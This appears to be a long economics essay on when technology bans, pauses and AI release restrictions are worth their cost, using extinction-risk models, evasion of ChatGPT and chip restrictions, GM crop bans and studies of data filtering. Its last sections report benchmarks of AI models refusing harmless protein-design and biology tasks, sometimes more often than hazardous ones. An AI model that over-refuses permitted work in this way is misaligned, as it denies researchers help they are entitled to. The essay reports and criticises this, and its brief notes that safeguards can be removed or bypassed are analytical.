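*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, treats both the passage of time and wider use of a technology as sources of evidence about it. A complete ban cuts off the evidence from use. If a danger appears only at scale, the government will know no more about it when the ban is due to end, and will have no better grounds for lifting it. Other dangers, such as a drug's slow side effects, take years to appear at any scale. People can learn a lot about those during a pause that keeps the technology in limited use.

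The company developing a technology usually knows more about it than the regulator. It may also be more eager to continue, because it would get a large share of the gains or suffer little of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adjustable cap on the technology's scale gives the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company learns. The company faces no penalty below the cap, so it has good reason to slow down when it gets bad news, but it has to stop at the cap however optimistic it is.

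A tax offers less protection. Disasters such as pandemics and market crashes are rare and sudden, so a company may see nothing go wrong for years. It could become just confident enough to keep paying the tax and expanding when society would want it to stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that with many kinds of tax, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. The paper also calls holding up technology for ever "a different kind of tragedy".

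The adjustable cap is also the only policy with this best guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This affects whether a ban will end, because a promise to lift a ban in five years is unreliable if the officials in charge by then would prefer to keep the ban. With an adjustable cap, the regulator does not need to promise anything, because raising the cap is in its own interest whenever the evidence is good.

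Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in retrospect that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. They write that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. This is a good illustration of learning by doing, but it is weaker support for their judgment of the letter, because a risk can be unwise to take even if it turns out well.

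### Growth against extinction

Extinction is hard to fit into these models, because they measure damage in lost output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose that using advanced AI makes people 10% richer every year but also carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones finds that people should keep using it as long as

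growth rate / annual risk > value of a year of life, measured in years of spending

The left side is 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year each, so the right side, which is the ratio of the two, is about 6, and the gamble is worth starting. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the right side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

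How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of people's spending adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches an upper limit, in a way many economists think realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the left side is only 5, so they should never start.

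Jones then considered a single gamble, in which everybody either dies at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, and well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
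|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does. Halving the death rate in the model would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

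The loss from banning such an AI would therefore depend mostly on whether medicine could halve the death rate using only narrower, safer systems. If it could, the dangerous AI would add little except wealth, which would justify hardly any risk of extinction. Otherwise, the ban would forfeit a great deal.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about wealth. They find that, with realistic attitudes to risk, society should pay heavily to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might do best to forgo the technology if some risk remains. The result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit.

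Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, and counting extinction as worse would lower every figure in the table. His single gamble also leaves out the option to wait, although he notes that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause and, after correcting an error in the code, reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

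### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written two papers on the cost of delay that point in nearly opposite directions, because they count different people.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that preventing extinction matters far more than avoiding delay, even when counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if people eventually settle the galaxies around ours, every second of delay means that more than ten trillion people who could have lived never will. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction would forfeit all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the benefits were spread evenly over a billion years, for example, a 10-million-year delay would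 forfeit 1% of them.

Ordinary discounting overturns this result. Suppose that a delay raises the chance of a good future from 90% to 91%. With ρ at 5%, that improvement justifies a delay of less than three months if the benefits start late, and less than seven months if they catch up. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but it does not hold at the rates governments use to assess roads and power stations. Many philosophers think it is wrong to value people less because they live later, and would therefore consider those rates mistaken.

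Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. They can expect to live another 40 years on average. He supposes that superintelligent AI would cure ageing, so that people of every age would face the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today and live for another 1,400 years or so. If the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it raises average life expectancy when

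(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is hard to accept as a guide to policy. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years each. Bostrom also considers more cautious versions of the model, in which each further year of life is worth less than the one before, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. At the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the analysis leaves out the view that avoiding extinction matters most.

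He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In the simplest version, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

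| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Ordinary causes kill about 2.5% of people in each year of waiting, so a delay is generally worthwhile only while research removes about that many percentage points of risk a year. Waiting achieves too little if research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. But if the risk at launch is 80%, waiting is worthwhile even with slow research, because most of the people who die in the meantime would not have survived the launch either.

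Bostrom expects research to progress fastest just after someone has built the system, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best launch date differs even among people alive today, because old and sick people gain from an earlier launch, while the young and healthy have more time to wait for a safer one.

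The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, he wrote that he was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. His worry makes sense even on Bostrom's assumptions if the risk is high and research is reducing it quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best launch date is four years away, when the risk will have fallen to about 3%.

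### Whether the time buys safety

All these delays depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studied what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. Gan modelled an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and may fall at most a year behind its original schedule. The model's figures come from the judgements of forecasters, who put the risk at 75% if the company develops AI at full speed for 18 months.

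In one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can keep to that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to continue the safety research. The total risk falls to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. But customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

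If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' figures imply, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of research before development starts, and customers lose 4.1% over five years. If the research is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both commitments, and the regulator has to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

Gan also separates the danger of having an AI model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the danger of training while it lasts, but existing models stay as dangerous as they were. If development only slows, then without better safety research, people still face the danger of training each stronger model and live with each dangerous model for longer.

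### Do governments lift their bans?

Every calculation so far assumes that the delay ends. Most of the roughly 40 large bans in Kevin Kelly's history did end, but he found that bans tend to last about as long as a technology normally takes to become obsolete. If so, such bans do more than postpone a technology's benefits. People who get a technology back just as something better replaces it have lost nearly all of its benefits, even if they are free to use the replacement.

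*The Futility of Prohibition* also lists bans that lasted for centuries: one century for guns in Japan, two for silk-reeling machines in Italy and three for ocean-going exploration ships in China. By either delay formula, a ban of three centuries forfeits more than 99% of a technology's value. Kelly expects modern bans to be shorter because technology changes faster, but his chart leaves out bans that are still in force.

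His list doesn't show why governments lifted the bans either. For the fourth premise to hold, a government has to notice that a ban is a mistake and act on it fairly soon. Several of the American restrictions described earlier did end, but few of them ended quickly:

| Restriction | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on funding for dangerous virus experiments | 2014 to 2017 | Officials set up a review process |
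| Limits on funding for stem cell research | 2001 to 2009 | A new president took office |
| Ban on human trials of strep A vaccines | 1970s to 2000s | The regulator withdrew an outdated rule |
| Export limits on strong encryption | 1954 to 2000 | Technology companies and online businesses objected |

These cases are not a fair sample, because all four restrictions ended and some do not. Germany, for example, never reopened its nuclear reactors. The four cases do suggest that bans last longest when nobody with influence knows what they are losing. American software companies could count the sales they were losing to foreign competitors and lobbied for years, while people who died of strep A could not know that a vaccine might have saved them. Bans on research are especially likely to last because nobody can identify the discoveries they prevent.

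Bostrom describes another way in which a short pause on AI could become permanent. When the pause is due to end, officials may extend it a little, and then do the same the next time. If they are neither old nor ill, waiting another few decades may be in their own interest, and their successors will be in the same position. He thinks competition between countries or companies would probably prevent this, but a single world authority might put off the decision indefinitely.

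Even a small chance that a ban becomes permanent can matter more than the planned delay. A two-year ban forfeits 3.9% of the value if the technology catches up. If there is also a 10% chance that the government never lifts it, the expected loss is

0.9 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.5%

and about three-quarters of that comes from the chance of permanence. An expiry date helps, because the ban then ends unless the government acts to renew it. It also means that a ban on something truly dangerous can lapse because legislators were busy or could not agree.

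## Bans that only some people or countries obey

The fifth premise is that a ban binds the people who would do harm. American export limits on encryption largely failed to do this, because anyone with something to hide could download PGP. When a ban doesn't bind these people, those who obey it lose the technology's benefits while much of the harm remains.

### Two compliance rates

Let *b* and *h* now describe what a ban would do if it reached everybody. Let *u* be the share of honest users it actually binds, and *w* the share of wrongdoers, counting both those who obey and those whom the police catch in time. The ban is worthwhile when

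*w* × *h* × *H* > *u* × *b* × *B*

In the opening example, a ban that everyone obeys is barely worthwhile, since it prevents 16 units of harm and gives up 15 units of benefit. If 90% of honest users but only 30% of wrongdoers obey it, the ban prevents 4.8 units of harm and gives up 13.5 units of benefit, nearly three times as much.

Evasion matters less when honest users have good substitutes. The table keeps *u* at 90% and shows how many wrongdoers the ban in the example has to bind to break even:

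| *b* | Benefit lost | Lowest *w* that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 13.5 | 84% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the people who evade the ban are typical, and they probably aren't. Among honest users, those who need the technology most are the most likely to evade the ban, so the true loss may be smaller than 13.5 units. But the most determined wrongdoers will also evade it. If the 30% whom the ban stops are petty offenders who would have done only a tenth of the total harm, the ban prevents 1.6 units of harm rather than 4.8.

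### What makes a ban hard to evade

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China's government restricts it too. At first, signing up required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country, but people elsewhere could buy both online. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, measured how well the restriction worked among scientists. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on papers scientists posted online after the release.

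By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of papers from China and 11% of papers from countries where it was legal. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public. Chinese scientists may have wanted more help with English, but Bao and colleagues also found more use in restricted countries when they compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Word choice in abstracts is indirect evidence, and scientists may be unusually good at getting round a block. Even so, a restriction that scientists can evade by buying a phone number is unlikely to stop professional fraudsters.

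A ban is much harder to evade if the technology needs something scarce and bulky that few companies sell. For example, a private company can't easily enrich uranium in secret. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that frontier AI is similar, since training it takes huge data centres and hardly anyone keeps dozens of top AI chips at home. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, so a rule needs only a few firms to cooperate.

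Better inspection can also reduce the burden of a ban on honest users. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was only running existing models and not training a stronger one, the data centre could stay open. That would both raise *w* and lower *b*.

These advantages could shrink as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, although *Muddling along* expects this progress to slow under a long pause because money and talent would move to other industries. The advantages also apply only to building a model, not to copying one. A finished model is a file, and once a developer publishes its weights, controlling large data centres does little to stop people from running it.

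Countries that make the scarce input also have to agree with one another. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all limit sales of chipmaking machines to China, but differences in their rules have let Japanese and Dutch companies sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not. According to BusinessLIVE's *China bought nearly $40bn in chip gear despite Western curbs* (2025), a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese firms legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, when many of the limits began.

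### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, four months after its release, and let it return on 28 April. The authority objected to the way OpenAI collected personal data, not to anything users did, so the ban offers little evidence about misuse. But it came suddenly and affected only one country, which let economists compare Italians with their neighbours.

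In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They mainly measured releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, those in Italy became about 50% less likely to publish a release in the first two business days of the ban, and then recovered.

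Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT block. On the first working day, an index of Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, use of the hardest-to-block version of Tor, which also hides a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers produced less because they spent time getting around the block, and that they then regained access to ChatGPT.

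The finding of a dramatic fall did not hold up well. Releases are rare, and broader measures of output showed no clear change even in the first study. A revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it. It found no significant overall effect on output, though Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this may be because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

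Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant loss.

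The longer study better shows what programmers lost in a month without ChatGPT, because they can rely on earlier work for a few days. But some of its results are hard to reconcile. Bonabi and colleagues attribute a 9.6% increase in activities such as reviewing other people's code to ChatGPT, yet these activities did not fall significantly when the ban began. They rose above their original level after it ended, which is odd if ChatGPT had already been supporting them before the ban.

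The two teams also disagree about whether Italians had substitutes for ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in 2024. The dates support Bonabi and colleagues, so most Italians who lost ChatGPT had few other chatbots to use. Programmers could pay for GitHub Copilot, which completes code, but Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many switched. The loss was as large in programming languages that Copilot fully supported as in those it didn't.

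Italian financial analysts seem to have obeyed the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians' reports showed fewer signs of AI use, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate. An earlier paper by the same team, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than less exposed firms. Four weeks without an early chatbot can't have cut a company's value by 9%, so if the estimate is right, investors must have feared a much longer ban.

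Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid tools such as Tor on their computers. The ban therefore restricted office workers more than people at home, when a ban meant to stop misuse should do the opposite. It worked much better as a way to put pressure on OpenAI, a single, visible company that wanted to keep its Italian customers and answered the authority's concerns within a month.

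These results are weak evidence of how much damage a similar ban would do now. In 2023 programmers typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, and companies have organised work around them, so losing all such systems would do far more damage. Losing just one company's chatbot might do less damage than it did then, because there are now many others. In a month-long ban, people can also put off a difficult job or wait for the service to return, but if the ban lasted several years they would have to retrain, hire or move.

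### Genetically modified crops

Some countries ban genetically modified (GM) crops and others allow them. Nearly all GM crops survive a common weedkiller, make a toxin that kills certain insects, or do both. Farmers in the United States, Argentina, Canada and a few other countries began planting them in 1996, while the European Union, Russia and much of Africa kept them out. By 2020 only 29 countries allowed farmers to grow them commercially, and another 42 allowed imports.

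*National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) estimates what countries lost by banning GM crops. Hansen and Wingender compared the four main crops that have GM varieties with crops that had none, such as rice and wheat, before and after each country approved GM crops. They then compared these changes with those in countries that kept their bans. This removes the effect of anything that helped or hurt all of a country's crops, such as a drought, and anything that affected one crop worldwide, such as a better conventional seed. The data cover 120 countries from 1986 to 2019.

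Ten years after approval, yields of the GM crops were about 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. The gains were largest in warm, poor countries, where insects and weeds are more common and farmers have less money to control them. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize could raise India's maize yields by up to 64%. In a country like the United States, only cotton yields rise. American farmers grow the other GM crops anyway because they make weeds and pests cheaper to control.

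| Crop | World output lost in 2019 if GM varieties had not existed | Extra world output in 2019 if no country had banned them |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% |
| Soybeans | 5% | 4% |

GM crops added about $39 billion to the value of the world's harvest in 2019, and the bans prevented another $69 billion, nearly two-thirds of the possible gain. The world got most of the benefit of GM cotton because people don't eat the fibre, so growers can sell it almost anywhere.

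Sub-Saharan Africa loses the most because it is warm and poor, grows a lot of maize and cotton, and relies on farming for a large part of its economy. Many African governments keep their bans partly because they fear losing exports to Europe. Mexico approved GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew approval almost at once because its honey producers feared losing sales in Europe. European consumers could do without GM crops, but their caution also affected much poorer farmers who had far more to gain from them.

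The $69 billion figure values crops at current prices, which is not the same as realised value, because bigger harvests push prices down and GM seed costs more. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies*, built a model of world farming that allows for such adjustments. In their preliminary results, GM varieties raise potential maize yields by 39% to 46% worldwide, but crop prices fall by only 1.3% and people consume only 0.3% more farm goods. They have not yet estimated the effect of the bans, and their model leaves out animal feed, a major use of crops. They expect future varieties to bring larger gains.

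Trade made the bans cheaper for the countries that had them, but also less protective. China banned farmers from growing GM soybeans but came to import about a third of the world's soybean harvest, largely from countries in the Americas that grow GM varieties. If eating animals raised on GM soybeans were dangerous, the ban would not have protected Chinese consumers, and any damage to the land from growing them would have happened in Brazil or Argentina instead.

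Hansen and Wingender consider the health fears unfounded and report a scientific consensus that GM crops are on balance good for the environment. If they are right, *H* is close to zero and the bans would be unjustified even if everyone obeyed them. But Choices' *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* points out that opponents also worry about biosafety and distrust the regulators, and evidence about yields can't settle those objections by itself.

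### American limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began to bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to keep its lead in AI and military technology, so supporters of the limits count any slowdown in Chinese AI as harm prevented. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, so the slowdown is hard to measure in months.

Chinese companies have clearly been short of chips. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and favours strict limits, compared the two countries' supplies. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he expected the Chinese company Huawei to get about 200,000 of its 910B AI chips that year, while American companies planned to install more than 14 million AI processors. The Chinese figure covers only one type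 of chip and assumes that production had not grown since 2024, but the American figure is about 70 times as large.

Demand for American chips also suggests that Chinese buyers lack a good domestic substitute. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. By the end of May, companies had asked for permission to sell China 3.4 million H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The US government approved 879,000, but very few had arrived by July, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

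However, Chinese developers found other ways to get computing power. They can legally rent chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China.

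If DePue is right, the limits have done more to reduce the number of chips in China than to keep good ones from the best developers. Having fewer chips still slows those developers somewhat, because they can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. But *w* is then lowest for the companies the limits were most meant to slow, while ordinary Chinese firms with no data centre in Malaysia go without good chips.

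The US government tried to close this gap in November 2026. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence to buy the most advanced chips. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), overseas data centres that serve customers in China and certain other countries must also identify who is using their computers. The rule is too new to have shown results.

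American companies lost a lot of business. Nvidia's revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. By December, the company had lost its entire share of the Chinese market, Tom's Hardware reported in *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that this market could be worth $50 billion by 2026, though he was campaigning against the export limits and had reason to choose a high figure.

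The true loss is smaller than the lost sales, because revenue isn't profit and, with AI chips scarce everywhere, Nvidia could sell much of the same output to other customers. China's government had also told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would have lost some of these sales anyway. Tighter limits on chipmaking machines might hurt more, because China accounted for nearly 39% of the five leading suppliers' sales in 2024.

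The limits have also encouraged China to make better chips. The search for substitutes made the CFC ban cheaper to comply with, but here it makes the limits less effective, since every improvement in Huawei's chips gives Chinese developers a better alternative. American officials seem to have allowed the H200 partly for this reason, hoping that Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia. Moolenaar suggested a different compromise, keeping the limit just above whatever China can produce in quantity and raising it as Chinese factories improve. Sellers would then keep part of the market while giving buyers little that they could not get at home.

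### What a partial ban can still do

Supporters of partial bans reply that even wrongdoers who evade a ban may have to wait longer and pay more. This helps, but usually not much by itself. In the example, suppose the harm would arrive evenly over fifty years, and the ban delays the 70% of wrongdoers who evade it by five years. That delay prevents another 1.1 units of harm, bringing the total prevented to 5.9, still less than half of the 13.5 units of benefit that honest users lose. The delay can be worth much more if other people use the five years to build defences.

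A partial ban can also influence people it doesn't legally bind. *Muddling along* argues that American safety rules seem to have held back nuclear power research worldwide, and that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them. When a researcher in China altered the genes of human embryos, the authorities arrested him. But some governments only pretend to accept such norms. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them in secret.

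A norm has little direct effect on terrorists, but it may still limit what they can do. For example, if every capable laboratory refuses to make the first mirror bacterium, terrorists who would ignore any ban have nothing to steal or copy.

Norms can also spread the harm from a mistaken ban, as with GM crops in Africa. They can be hard to reverse, and few countries have changed their policy on GM crops since adopting one.

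## Restricting the release of AI models

When an AI company restricts its own model, the restriction affects only people who use that model, so how much benefit and harm it removes depends heavily on what alternatives people have. The narrowest restrictions remove one kind of knowledge from the model or block certain requests. Broader ones limit who may use the model, or withhold it from everyone outside the company. Researchers have mostly studied these restrictions by testing which questions models can answer and which requests they refuse, which provides only indirect evidence about *b* and *h*.

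### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model learns from text, so a developer that doesn't want it to know about biological weapons can delete the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models they trained from scratch. They were mainly interested in *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, and people who have the weights can often undo them with a little more training. Knowledge that a model never had should be harder to add.

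The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms taken from a collection of papers on risky biology. It kept the documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, and flagged the rest. A second program, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged whether each flagged document was really about a dangerous topic. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text. Even the two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

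O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. They didn't test whether the models could help someone build a weapon. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the models never saw the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology.

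The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about risky biology. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

These results suggest that *b* is very small for most users. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of the tests of ordinary knowledge because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous topics. Virologists are most likely to need the deleted documents, and the study doesn't show how much they would lose. A company that runs the model on its own computers could reduce that loss by giving trusted users a separate library of the missing material, since the filtered models could still use information given to them.

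That ability also limits *h*. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, and none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. But a wrongdoer who can already find the right passage gets less help from a model that interprets it. Frontier models are also far larger than the ones in the study, and may be better at inferring what the filter removed.

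Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has used the same method to limit a model's hacking ability. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model hundreds of times larger than those of O'Brien and colleagues. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from both the training text and the exercises the model practised on, but kept general coding material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Moonshot said that even the filtered model did better than its predecessor.

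These scores don't measure *h*. An attacker who fails can try again. If attempts were independent, two would succeed 96% of the time with the filtered model and 99% with the unfiltered one, so the filter would hardly matter. But if the filtered model can never solve certain hard problems, and those problems are what protect hospitals and banks, a loss of 9.5 points could prevent a great deal of harm. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also leaves out everything else an attack requires, such as choosing a victim, avoiding detection and turning stolen access into money.

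Harm also depends on what attackers could use instead. Publishing a model does little extra harm if one just as good at hacking is already free to download, but otherwise even a score of 81% could matter. Moonshot seems to have considered this. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company as saying that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

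Most users probably lost little, since Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills. Security teams may have lost more, because they look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else checks. A lower score on the test means less misuse but also less of this benefit, and the company's figures don't show which fell more.

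### Refusals and filters

Many companies let a model learn dangerous material and then try to stop it from revealing it. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they run a separate filter that can block a request before it reaches the model. Determined people can sometimes get around both safeguards. The safeguards' effect on honest users is easier to measure than their effect on wrongdoers, because researchers can send a model ordinary scientific requests and count the refusals.

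In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models refuse requests for protein design, a common task in drug research. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. Each set repeated the same task with three proteins: one from a harmless human source, one from a dangerous germ, and one from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. In May 2026 they sent the requests to 19 models, which refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless requests, depending on the model.

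They also wrote 15 requests that openly asked for help with something harmful and had no legitimate purpose. Dividing the refusal rate for these requests by the refusal rate for harmless ones gives a rough version of the first half of Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% | 33 |
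| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 3.8% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 57.9% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 1.3 |

For a technology that does five times as much good as harm, the ratio has to exceed 5, so Grok and Gemini pass easily and the other three fail. But the threshold would be much lower if a single misuse could start a pandemic. Real wrongdoers are also unlikely to state their aims as openly as in the 15 requests.

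The difference between the two Claude models is harder to defend. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, while both refused every request in the harmful set and every request about the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. As far as these tests can show, the newer version raised *b* without raising *h*. A low *b* isn't enough on its own either, since Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.4% of the harmless requests but also only 1.3% of the harmful ones.

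*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tried something closer to real misuse, in which the danger is hidden. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One of the routine tasks was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, much as researchers do when developing antivenoms. The team tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them act as agents.

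The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so their ratio was below 1, worse than that of a filter that blocked requests at random. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined another 4%. The filters seemed to react to alarming words rather than to the biology.

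This was a hard test for a filter, because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the writers had kept such words out of the hazardous tasks. Most of the researchers whose employers are named work for LatchBio or American Wetware, biotechnology companies with an interest in models that answer biologists' questions. The researchers also say that refusing a routine task isn't always wrong, since some published research could help someone do harm.

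Having the model judge whether each request is safe might help, but the evidence is thin. When Wintermute and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when simply asked to do the tasks. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, about five times as many as before, so more caution raised *b* as well as *h*.

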